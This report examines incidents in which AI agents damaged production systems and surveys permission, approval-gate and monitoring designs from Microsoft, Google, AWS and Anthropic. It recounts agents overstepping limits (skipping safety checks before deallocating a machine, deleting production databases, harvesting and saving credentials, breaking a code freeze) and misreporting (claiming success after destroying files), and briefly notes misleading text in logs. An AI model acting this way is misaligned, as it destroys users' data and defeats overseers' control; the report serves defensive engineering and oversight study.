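The incident at Microsoft involved the same product as the 3:47 AM example. The agent's instructions were to *deallocate* virtual machines, which means shutting them down and releasing their hardware, after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it found a past case in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, treated the new case as a match and deallocated the machine.

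Microsoft sums this up as "right authority, wrong action". The agent had valid permission to deallocate machines. Microsoft had an approval policy, but the command took a path that the policy didn't intercept. The company has since required human approval for every production change.

Microsoft doesn't say what the machine was running, whether anyone lost service or how engineers restored it. Deallocation normally leaves a machine's main disks intact, so recovery was probably easier than at PocketOS if Azure had spare hardware. Nobody has publicly disputed the account, but Microsoft is its only source.

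Past cases are often useful, as in the 3:47 AM example, but here the agent relied on one instead of evidence about the current machine. The last two checks exist to catch machines that pass the first three but are still unsafe to switch off. If five in every hundred machines that pass the first three checks would fail one of the last two, an agent that skips those two will wrongly switch off all five, however many safe deallocations it remembers. The failed logging service was also a reason for more caution, since it may have been a sign of a wider fault.

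### Wrong beliefs, excessive permissions and missing recovery paths

An agent that misunderstands the system does harm only if its permissions allow it to act on the mistake. How long the harm lasts depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. The four incidents combine these causes differently:

| Incident | Wrong belief | Permission | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | not public | the engineer's role was broader than expected | about 13 hours, by a method that is not public |
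| PocketOS | the deletion would affect only staging (the agent's explanation) | a token for managing domains could delete volumes | about two days, from Railway's backups |
| Replit | unclear before the deletion; afterwards, that rollback was impossible | an agent doing development work could change live data | by the next day, through a rollback |
| Azure | a past case could replace two missing checks | the role was valid, but the approval policy missed the action | not public |

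If its token had been correctly limited, the agent at PocketOS could have made the same wrong guess and just received an error message. Narrower permissions would have helped less at Microsoft, because the agent's task was to deallocate machines. It needed a way to check whether this particular deallocation was safe, which a list of permitted commands can't provide.

An agent's real permissions also include the access given by any credentials it can find or obtain. Microsoft reports another incident, from an early test, in which the agent's temporary GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code to work out how login worked, asked a researcher to complete a login, and saved the new credentials for later use. At PocketOS, the agent also looked for another way to proceed when a credential problem blocked its task.

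PocketOS and Replit both had a means of recovery, but the people who needed it didn't know whether it would work. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

An agent that is wrong about what it has done can also fail to recover from the mistake. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Each move then destroyed a file. The agent checked the original folder, found it empty and reported success. The folder would have been empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed, so the check could not reveal the mistake. When the user asked the agent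 to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to come from outside the agent.

### Was the agent or its access at fault?

Amazon argues that anyone with the same role could have caused the December outage, so the involvement of its AI tool, Kiro, was a "coincidence". Engineers with broad permissions broke production long before AI agents existed, and a narrower role would probably have prevented this outage. LeadDev accepts that human error is "technically" the likely explanation. But while the permissions made the deletion possible, they don't explain why Kiro deleted an environment that customers were using when a less drastic repair may have been available.

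The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) adds that a human engineer probably wouldn't scrap and rebuild a system except in dire circumstances. The article admits this is the reporter's guess, but the PocketOS incident gives it some support. The company's token had always been able to delete the database, but Crane had created it for managing domains and had no reason to use it for anything else. This became a real danger when an agent searched the files for any credential that would work. Permissions that are tolerable for a person who knows their purpose may therefore be too broad for an agent.

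Quinn objects to Amazon's response more than to its tools. He argues that the company credits AI for productivity gains but blames engineers when AI fails, and that mandatory peer review depends on the workforce Amazon has been cutting. He does not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous, or that Amazon's outages are unusually frequent or severe.

Microsoft accepts that its agent made the wrong choice, but its main remedy, like AWS's, is controls around the agent. It reasons that better models will make fewer mistakes but won't reduce the damage each mistake can do. Companies can therefore agree on tighter controls without agreeing on blame. The dispute over blame matters more when a company decides whether an agent should inherit an engineer's permissions. If the tool makes no difference, as Amazon argues, there is little reason to give the two different permissions. The PocketOS incident,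 however, is a reason to give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer.

### How far incident reports can be trusted

Almost everyone who described these incidents had a stake in how they were explained. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway and Microsoft sell their own agents, and Crane was a customer in the middle of a crisis. Rosner-Uddin's main sources were anonymous. These accounts may still be true, but the most reliable facts are probably those that someone admitted against their own interest, as when Railway acknowledged that its API deleted volumes immediately.

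Public incident databases mostly repeat press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports on the Cost Explorer outage, including Amazon's reply. Its date of 15 December is approximate, according to an editor's note. An automatic classifier recorded "AI" as the main cause, which Amazon disputes.

Summaries can also repeat early accounts that are out of date. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Railway recovered the data, and the 30-hour figure is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post.

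Accounts also differ in small details. SaaStr writes that Lemkin warned the Replit agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change code during the freeze. In The Register, his remark about the eleven warnings follows a different complaint, that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Some reports have only one source. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, wrote that he had asked the company's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. By his account, it deleted the database, set up a new one and erased a disk holding about 400 MB of production backups. This would be closer to a remediation agent's work than the incidents at PocketOS or Replit, because it began with a fault to diagnose. The thread is marked as solved, but no public reply confirms or corrects his account.

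Severe incidents are also more likely to become public. A deleted database makes news, but a needless restart that prolongs an outage by two minutes probably doesn't, even if it happens far more often. More of the well-known incidents involve coding agents than remediation agents, but this doesn't show that coding agents are more dangerous, because more people may be using them.

Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody counts the changes that went well. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be about one failure in 53 if agents made 10,000 risky changes, but one in 53,000 if they made 10 million. Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools has the same problem. Readers could test it only if Amazon published how many production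 changes its engineers and its agents each made on comparable tasks, and how many in each group caused an outage.

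## What should a remediation agent be permitted to do?

The agents at PocketOS and Replit did damage because they could reach live data that their tasks didn't require. Security engineers try to prevent this with *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adapts this principle for agents so that permissions fit the current task and change with it. This is difficult for a remediation agent because its next task depends on what breaks. Teams therefore combine several limits, each of which stops only some mistakes.

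### A separate identity

Every program that changes production runs under an identity that determines what it may do. The easiest choice for an agent is the identity of the engineer using it, and AWS employees said the company did this with Kiro. This can give the agent broad access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an engineer who logs in with an older kind of access token that covers whole code repositories. An agent using that token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the engineer can reach.

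At Google, a remediation agent must have its own identity and receive permissions only when it needs them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues fear that "a single errant prompt" could otherwise bring down services worldwide. Because the agent has its own identity, the logs also show whether it or an engineer made a change.

An agent with its own identity can still have broad permissions. AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026, but KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent with a broad role can still do whatever the role allows. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, that agent can also ask to borrow an administrator's permissions for a single operation that its own identity isn't allowed to perform. The administrator's role therefore sets the limit on what the agent can do, although a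 person has to agree each time.

### Short-lived credentials

The token that the agent at PocketOS found would have been useless if it had expired. Tokens for AWS's new agent identities last at most an hour, and certificates last between one and twelve hours (林, 2026, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*). These limits make forgotten credentials much less dangerous, but an agent can still do damage before its credentials expire, since the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds.

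Microsoft limits each credential to a single use, for one operation on one destination. The agent holds only a placeholder, which a program outside its environment replaces with the real credential as the request leaves. This prevents the agent from saving a credential for later or using it for something else, but the agent can still make the wrong request. For example, Microsoft's agent had valid permission to shut down a virtual machine, but did so after skipping two safety checks.

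AWS similarly narrows permissions for its operations agent. Until August 2026, the agent could only investigate. Takayama (2026) tested its new write access in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The customer gives the agent a role, which AWS describes as a ceiling on its permissions. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second policy that covers only that operation and that resource. The agent can do only what both the role and the policy allow.

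The ready-made role permits nearly everything except managing identities and credentials. A second policy prevents an agent approved to add one network route from using the same session to change a database. AWS still advises customers to restrict the role to the actions they want to allow. That seems wise, since the role would be the main remaining limit if the second policy were wrong.

### One service, one group or a whole subscription

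An agent can behave well for months under a role that would let it take down the company. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, therefore argue that researchers should examine both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. Engineers use the term *blast radius* for the extent of the harm that one wrong action can do.

Azure sorts resources into groups, and groups into subscriptions. Suppose an agent has permission only to restart services, and an online shop's group contains 12 services, including the payment service. The company's subscription contains 150 services from several teams, and each service runs as a single copy. Microsoft's *Run modes* includes a sample restart with a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, so assume a full minute.

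| Scope of the restart permission | Services it covers | Worst case if the agent restarts everything it can |
|---|---|---|
| the payment service | 1 | customers can't pay for a minute |
| the shop's group | 12 | the whole shop is down for a minute or more |
| the subscription | 150 | every team's product is down, perhaps along with the tools for repairing them |

Larger outages could last much longer than a minute, because services that start together with empty caches may overload the databases behind them, and some services can't start until others are running.

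Narrowly scoped permissions block many of an agent's mistakes. If an agent allowed to restart only the payment service confuses it with another team's payroll service, Azure rejects the restart. But the scope limits only which services the agent can disrupt, not for how long. Repeated needless restarts, all of them permitted, could still use up the payment service's monthly error budget.

An agent sometimes needs a wider scope. If the payment service hangs because it is waiting for the shopping-cart service, an agent that can restart only the payment service can't fix the problem. Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource, using resource groups for production, and granting write access to a whole subscription only for development and testing. That advice assumes that teams have grouped their resources with the agent's permissions in mind. If another team's database is in the shop's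 group, the agent's permissions cover that database too.

The actions an agent can take matter as much as the resources it can act on. In Azure, a custom role can permit only restarts, while the standard Contributor role lets an agent manage everything within its scope. An agent with the Contributor role on only the payment service could change the service's configuration so that it no longer starts. For the shop, that might be worse than one needless restart of all 12 services.

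### Narrow tools or a command line

Azure SRE Agent can run any command that its permissions allow in `az`, Azure's command-line program, except for a short list of forbidden ones. This lets through harmful commands that nobody thought to forbid. AWS instead maintains a list of supported actions, which blocks useful ones left off by oversight.

Takayama's test shows a drawback of AWS's choice. He removed a firewall rule so that an application could no longer reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan to put the rule back. The role permitted this action, but AWS refused to run the plan because the action wasn't on the list. In a second test, the application had lost its connection through a network gateway. The agent planned to add a route, which is a supported action, and the application recovered after Takayama approved the plan.

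A team can narrow a tool further by limiting its inputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the list of visible tools and the inputs to each call as separate places to apply least privilege. For example, an agent can't restart the wrong service with a `restart_payments` tool that takes no inputs, though it may still use the tool at the wrong time.

Giving an agent a powerful tool for rare emergencies is risky because it may also use that tool when there is no emergency. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

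### Rate limits, dry runs and a stop control

A rate limit slows down an agent that keeps repeating a mistake. If the agent may restart the payment service only once every 15 minutes, and each restart takes a minute, a restart loop causes four minutes of downtime an hour. That would still use up the month's error budget in about 11 hours, but someone would have time to notice. If several agents work on the same service, the limit has to count all of their actions together, or each of them could take down a different replica. A rate limit gives no protection against a single disastrous action, such as the one request sent by the agent at PocketOS.

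Google requires every system that agents can change to support a dry run, so that the agent, the safety checks and human reviewers can predict what an action would do. This helps most when an action would affect more than the agent expects. At PocketOS, a preview that named the production volume might have corrected the agent's guess that it was deleting test data, if the agent or a checking program had read it. A typical dry run of a restart lists the replicas that would stop, but doesn't show whether the remaining ones can carry the load or whether the restart would end the failure. Its result can also go out of date before the agent acts, as the first Enactor's check did in the AWS outage of October 2025.

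Engineers also need a way to stop every agent at once. Google's "Red Button" lets them act across the company to pause all actions in progress, block new ones or require approval for them. This is useful in a large outage, when many agents may react to the same failure and interfere with each other. But someone must first recognise that automation is part of the problem, which can take a while. In the AWS outage, engineers took almost three hours to turn off the automatic move between zones. Stopping agents also doesn't undo what they have already done, so a rollout that stops halfway leaves two versions of the program running.

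### Microsoft's command rules

Azure SRE Agent starts with read access to the resource groups the customer selects. If the customer selects none, its identity has no permissions. To let it make changes, the customer can grant individual roles by hand or choose a "Privileged" level, which adds write roles for the types of resource in those groups.

The agent won't take some actions even if its role permits them. It refuses to run `delete` and `remove` commands and directs the user to Azure's web portal instead. It also refuses all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys, to avoid exposing them. Before changing a resource, it checks for a *management lock*, a setting engineers use to protect important resources, and doesn't make the change if the lock makes the resource read-only. A team could lock its main database and still let the agent restart the services that use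 it.

These rules prevent some of the worst mistakes, including a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but an agent can still take a service down without deleting anything, for example by resizing its machine too far. The agent also checks that a subscription's ID has the right format, which catches a garbled ID but not a valid ID for the wrong subscription. One of Microsoft's examples of a write command, `az role assignment create`, grants permissions to an identity. An agent that restarts services doesn't need to do this, so a team should make sure the agent's role doesn't allow it.

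The read-only level still allows some changes. Microsoft gives every agent the Monitoring Contributor role for the whole subscription so that it can acknowledge and close alerts, but the role also lets it change monitoring settings. A read-only agent can't restart the payment service, but it could close an alert about that service, or about one outside the groups it was set up to watch. The Kiro team forbids its observer to close even a ticket. A company that wants a true observer would have to remove this role and close alerts some other way.

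### AI Operator and Actus at Google

In Azure, an agent's role determines whether it may restart a given service, no matter what time it is or how busy the service is. Google instead sends each proposed action through a separate program, Actus, which checks whether the action is safe at that moment.

When an alert arrives, AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents. It can start other agents to look more deeply into one part of the system. The on-call engineer can watch its reasoning and redirect it at each step. Suppose it decides to move traffic out of a faulty cell. It can't run the command itself, so it sends a request to Actus, which offers only a filtered list of mitigations. Actus fills in the details, turns the request into an exact plan and then checks it:

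1. It performs a dry run.
2. It confirms that the action relates to an open incident.
3. It looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.

If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, Actus sends the plan to a person, even if AI Operator can normally act alone. Otherwise, it carries out the plan and keeps checking whether the mitigation has succeeded.

For an action such as moving traffic out of a cell, the control plane also checks that there is enough spare capacity and applies rate limits across all callers. Moving traffic out of one of three equal cells is safe at night, when each is 40% busy and the other two would rise to 60%. At an evening peak of 70%, the other two would be overloaded. A capacity check allows the move at night and blocks it at the peak, which a fixed permission can't do because it allows the move at both times or neither.

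Papapanagiotou and colleagues want this check to work the same way for people and agents, and hold that no production tool should be able to take down production by itself. With such tools, the argument over whether Kiro or its operator caused the Cost Explorer outage would matter less, because the tool should have blocked the action in either case.

The check for conflicting actions could catch a rollback during a configuration push, which Google's engineers consider unsafe. The requirement for an open incident stops an agent from cleaning up production unprompted, but it protects only weakly against false alarms, which can also open incidents. Actus also offers little protection when a wrong diagnosis leads to a harmless action. If AI Operator mistakes a lost cache for a rise in demand and requests more servers, the plan could pass every check while the outage continues.

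Google's design takes more work to implement than Microsoft's. Every tool needs a dry run, every change has to pass through one gateway, and the gateway needs accurate, current capacity figures, which may be hard to get during an outage. A small company can set up Azure roles in an afternoon, and it could still copy parts of Actus, for instance by writing a short script that checks the load on the other replicas before each restart.

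Microsoft's engineers have since moved towards Google's view. They write that no policy can judge a restart from the command alone, because the right decision also depends on the target and the evidence. They are building an independent guard that scores all three, though they call this the least settled part of their design. Neither company has reported how often its checks stop harmful actions or block useful ones, so it isn't clear which design works better in practice.

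### Why a prompt is a weak limit

An instruction such as "never restart more than two replicas" would be a much simpler safeguard, but it can't block the action if the model disregards it. The model would usually comply, though the instruction is only one of many pieces of text that influence its next step. Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was an instruction of this kind.

In a Microsoft test, an agent that needed to read a screenshot uploaded it to a public text-recognition website. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network allowed the connection. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default, so the agent may still attempt the upload but can't complete it.

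Small failure rates add up because agents take many steps. Microsoft writes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident. If an agent had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule on each call, it would break the rule at least once in 18% of incidents with 200 calls. A permission system rejects the forbidden call every time, regardless of the agent's reasoning. It has to run where the agent can't change it, so Microsoft keeps the rules and credentials outside the virtual machine that runs the agent's code.

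In December, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that turns written guidelines into enforced rules. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Greenlight uses mathematical logic to prove that agents will stay within those rules. This addresses the unreliability of prompts, but the proof covers only the rule as written. KBY Technologies notes that consistent enforcement doesn't make a rule right. For example, an agent could perfectly obey a rule that lets it take down two replicas in a service that can spare only one.

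Instructions remain useful for judgements that are hard to express as permissions, such as preferring a rollback when a release went out just before the errors began. If the agent ignores an instruction, the enforced permissions still limit the damage.

### Text written by outsiders

Logs often include what users typed or what their software sent, and alerts may quote the logs. An agent investigating an incident therefore reads text from outside the company, some of which may mislead it, by accident or on purpose. AWS warns that logs and resource tags (labels attached to parts of a system) can carry such text, and makes its customers responsible for limiting who can write to the data its agent reads. That is practical for tags, but a public website can't restrict its logs to trusted visitors.

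Better models and filters reduce the risk that a remediation agent will go wrong. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that least privilege is also necessary, alongside defences that separate instructions from data. Limits on permissions apply regardless of why the agent went wrong. An agent permitted to restart only the payment service can't restart anything else, whether it misread a graph or relied on a misleading log entry.

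### Unfamiliar failures

Narrow permissions suit failures that the team expected. A team may let its agent restart the payment service, then have an outage caused by a missing firewall rule, as in Takayama's test. The agent can identify the cause and the repair, but customers must wait for a person to make it. Microsoft, which imposes many limits itself, calls restriction "only half the answer", because an agent that needs a person for every meaningful action hasn't removed much of that person's work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging a permission system by how often it refuses legitimate actions and how much it burdens users, as well as by the attacks it prevents.

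An agent without write access can still investigate and propose a repair. AWS's agent explains why it has refused an action and, where possible, how to carry it out by hand. If an engineer takes ten minutes to get to a computer, read the proposal and run the command, that delay uses 23% of the monthly error budget during a total outage of a service with a 99.9% availability target. The delay is significant, but a wrong change could easily do more harm.

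Agents are also most likely to make wrong changes when a failure is unfamiliar. Even the best agents in SREGym's spring tests failed most of the time on such problems. Until there are published results for newer models on them, unfamiliar failures seem a poor reason to grant broad write access.

Broad read access is easier to justify than broad write access, but it also needs limits. Microsoft's agent once found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. For write access, a team can start with a short list of permitted actions and extend it from experience. If engineers keep carrying out the same agent-proposed action by hand and it keeps working, that action is a good candidate for the list.

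## When should a person approve an action?

Even a permitted action can be wrong for the situation. An *approval gate* makes a proposed action wait until a person accepts or rejects it. The wait can prolong an outage, and the gate prevents harm only if the reviewer notices that the action is wrong. Companies therefore disagree about which actions need a gate.

### What the request must show

A reviewer should be able to judge an action without repeating the investigation. *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, by Elastic, which sells log-search software, gives an invented example in which one server of an online shop uses outdated prices from its cache. A workflow counts the matching errors in the last 30 minutes of logs, has an agent analyse them, then pauses to ask whether to clear that server's cache. The request shows the number of errors, the target, the action, its expected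 effect and the blast radius (one server), and refers the reviewer to the agent's analysis. If the reviewer declines, the workflow records the decision and changes nothing.

The agent should pause for approval immediately before the first step that could affect the service. It can search the logs without approval, but if it asks after making a change, the person can no longer prevent it.

Neither Elastic's sample request nor Microsoft's includes instructions for reversing the action. That matters little for a restart, but anyone approving a rollback or a new setting should see which version or value to restore if the errors get worse.

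The request should also describe a command's effect, because the command alone can be hard to judge. `kubectl scale deployment/payments --replicas=4` looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that ten replicas are running. "Reduce the payment service from ten replicas to four" is clearer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of file damage by agents, 31 of which involved approval prompts that gave users too little information. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

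A series of harmless requests can also add up to a harmful change. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links earlier actions to their combined consequence, and compares it with a screen that lists the same facts in chronological order. For example, if an agent asks to delete unhealthy replicas one at a time, the fourth request looks just like the first, but approving it could overload the service if the replacements for the first three are still starting. The request needs to show how many replicas are already out of service.

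### Who may approve

In Azure SRE Agent, only administrators can approve the agent's actions. In an example from Microsoft's *User roles*, an engineer asks for a repair, the agent drafts a plan, and a manager with the administrator role approves it. This adds a second opinion during the day, but at night it means waking a second person unless the on-call engineer is also an administrator. Google can require two people to approve a particular action in Gemini CLI, which makes more sense for moving a data centre's traffic than for restarting one replica.

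Users can bypass Azure's rule, however. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, and matching commands then run without approval. This works even if an administrator has set an "ask" rule, because "allow" takes priority over "ask". Microsoft intends "allow" rules of this kind for tools the user has already checked. To require an approval that users can't skip, an administrator can write a *hook*, a check that runs before each command and overrides the other settings.

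The record should name the person who approved the action. Elastic lists this as a requirement, but its sample chat message prints the reviewer's notes after "Approved by" instead of a name.

### Unanswered requests and outdated approvals

If nobody answers a request for approval, the action should not run. Elastic warns teams never to treat silence as approval. By default, its workflows pause for approval with no time limit, so an engineer who found a request the next morning could approve a restart for a failure that had ended hours before. Its sample workflow therefore expires after 30 minutes. Elastic suggests a limit of minutes for moving traffic during an outage and hours for planned maintenance. Customers still face an outage after a request expires, so the system should page someone else well before the limit.

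A time limit on approval requests gives only rough protection, because the system can change within seconds. Suppose an agent proposes `kubectl rollout undo` for the payment service, and an engineer rolls the service back by hand while the request is waiting. If someone then approves the request, the second rollback restores the broken version.

To prevent this, the gate can store the facts the decision depends on, such as the version that is running, and check them again just before the action. If they have changed, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again. The team must choose those facts carefully, because error counts and load change constantly during an outage, and if every change cancelled the approval, nobody could approve anything in time. For a restart, it may be enough to check that the same replica is still unhealthy and that the others can still carry its load.

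### Approving every change

The simplest policy is to require approval for every change, as Gemini CLI does. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give several reasons for this policy. A command that is safe in one state of the system can be unsafe in another. A rollback, for example, can be unsafe during a configuration push. The person who approves an action can check whether it makes sense and remains accountable for it, and the tool records both the proposal and the approval for audits. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expect to drop the requirement as confidence in agents and their safety systems grows. Google already lets another tool, AI Operator, handle minor incidents without approval.

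Microsoft objects that requiring approval for every action leaves a person "still operating the system one click at a time", which seems overstated for a single repair. Its documentation describes an engineer who spends five minutes investigating a problem and another ten finding the right page, making the change and checking it. An agent that reduces those 15 minutes to reading a proposal and pressing a button has removed most of the work. The objection is stronger when a repair needs 20 separate approvals, or when someone has to be woken up to approve it.

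### Microsoft's current position

Microsoft's statements about its agent appear to conflict. Its documentation from May 2026 describes two modes. In *Review mode*, the agent proposes changes to Azure infrastructure and waits for approval. In *Autonomous mode*, it makes them immediately and reports afterwards. In August, Microsoft's engineers wrote that "every mutation requires human approval" and called this their current production boundary.

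The documentation still listed both modes in late October. According to a November announcement in Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of blog posts, customers' settings still determined when the agent needed approval. Customers can therefore let the agent change production without asking. The August statement probably describes Microsoft's own use of the agent, though the article doesn't specify whose production it means.

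A new agent starts in Review mode, but an incident response plan, which tells it how to handle certain alerts, defaults to Autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so a team following this advice has to change the default in each plan. In Autonomous mode, even commands that an administrator has marked "ask" run without approval. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post chat messages without approval.

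### Approval by type of command

A team can reduce approval requests by requiring approval only for certain types of command. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts an agent's tools into those that read, write or delete, and lets administrators allow them, deny them or require approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking banned actions first, then automatically approving low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person. These rules are quick and predictable. Nearly all of the Kiro triage agent's calls were reads, so exempting reads would remove most approval requests for an agent with a similar workload.

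Rules based on the text of a command can miss other ways to do the same thing. In Azure, a pattern that blocks deletions in shell commands doesn't apply to Python scripts, which need their own rule. Microsoft's engineers also report closing a gap that allowed an action through one tool when it was blocked through another.

It's also hard to decide in advance which types of action are acceptable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for an agent. Only 26 of their 140 rules settled a decision in advance, and the rest told the agent to ask. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. The policies stopped less overreach than a design that relied only on users' approval.

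In the same study, a complete ban on access to private data would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking any action the tasks needed. Three other categories contained both needed and unwanted actions, so no fixed rule could have separated the two. For an agent that restarts services, a complete ban would probably also work for deleting storage volumes, because no restart requires it, but restarts themselves can be either needed or unwanted.

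### Approval by risk

The independent guard that Microsoft is building would instead decide case by case whether a person must approve an action. The agent could automatically restart a test machine that has clearly stopped responding, but it would need a person's approval to restart a critical database or any machine for which a safety check is missing. In the incident where Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after three of five checks, such a guard should have stopped the command for lack of evidence, if the command had passed through it.

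Google's Actus already works in a similar way. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that its risk assessment takes into account releases in progress, the remaining error budget, other incidents and the time of day.

People find it hard to agree on which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A guard that matches one reviewer's judgement will therefore often differ from another's. Teams can reduce this disagreement by defining risk for their own services, for instance by requiring approval for any action that would leave fewer than eight of ten replicas running.

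An agent can also misinterpret accurate evidence, as Claude did when it mistook a lost cache for a rise in demand. Microsoft wants its guard to check that evidence is corroborated as well as current, which might catch such a mistake.

### When a gate is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows why one policy doesn't suit every action. A gate pays when

p × r × H > d × c

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, r is the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, H is the harm a wrong action does, d is the delay in minutes, and c is the cost of the outage per minute.

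Suppose that 2% of proposals are wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of those, and a wrong action costs $100,000. The gate then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $1,400 per proposal. If approval takes six minutes and the outage costs $200 a minute, the delay costs $1,200, so the gate is just worth having. All of these figures are invented, and changing any one of them can reverse the answer:

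| Change to the example | Harm avoided | Cost of delay | Does the gate pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1,400 | $1,200 | yes |
| approval takes 15 minutes | $1,400 | $3,000 | no |
| the reviewer catches 30% | $600 | $1,200 | no |
| a wrong action costs $2,000 | $28 | $1,200 | no |
| a wrong action costs $1 million | $14,000 | $1,200 | yes |
| there is no outage | $1,400 | $0 | yes |

In the original example, the approval step is no longer worthwhile if it takes more than seven minutes or if the reviewer catches less than 60% of wrong actions. Even six minutes is optimistic at night. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that Google's engineers typically have five minutes just to acknowledge a page, which would leave one of the six minutes to read the proposal and decide.

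The model leaves out several things that could change the result. Delaying an action does customers no extra harm if the action wouldn't have ended the outage. If only 60% of proposals work, the expected cost of six minutes' delay falls from $1,200 to $720. But reviewers also reject some good proposals, which prolongs the outage, and reviewing takes time and disrupts their sleep. The cost per minute isn't constant, since an overload can become self-sustaining within seconds. H is also an average, so it may not reveal a small chance of a loss that the company couldn't survive. A company might reasonably require approval to guard against such a loss, even if acting at once is better on average.

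The model also treats the catch rate as fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second reviewer is likely to pay less attention to each action, so requiring approval for minor restarts could make the reviewer more likely to miss an action that would damage the database.

### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

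*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the most direct measurement of whether people notice a dangerous command among routine approval requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect beyond the test.

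Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which separately checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the gate in the invented example would save $272 per proposal and cost $1,200. An on-call engineer would probably catch more than 13.6%, because the testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing at stake, while an on-call engineer knows the service and has to deal with the consequences. Anthropic was also making the case for its classifier, which it has since made the default for many users. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure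 themselves.

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most of the individual actions are probably safe, and users may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so neither rate measures how well users catch mistakes. But the difference suggests that people examine a whole plan more closely than one command in a long series. A proposal to restart a service, with its evidence attached, is more like a plan.

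Anthropic also compared real sessions, but only those its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

In a case inside Anthropic that is closer to production work, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 *pods*, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

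Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people stop paying close attention after many requests, and some stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the actions had run under automatic approval, which some users turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Why people accept wrong advice

*Automation bias*, like fatigue, can lead people to approve bad actions. It is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it from aviation, the monitoring of automated systems and AI-assisted medical diagnosis. People follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system didn't flag. The size of the effect depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

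Researchers can measure this bias by counting how often wrong advice changes a judgement that was originally correct. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, uses this measure and cites an older finding that less experienced doctors were more likely to revise their diagnosis when a system disagreed with them. That fits Palcuie's observation that newcomers to his team readily accept the capacity explanation for a lost cache. Findings on time pressure are mixed, so urgency alone may not make engineers less critical.

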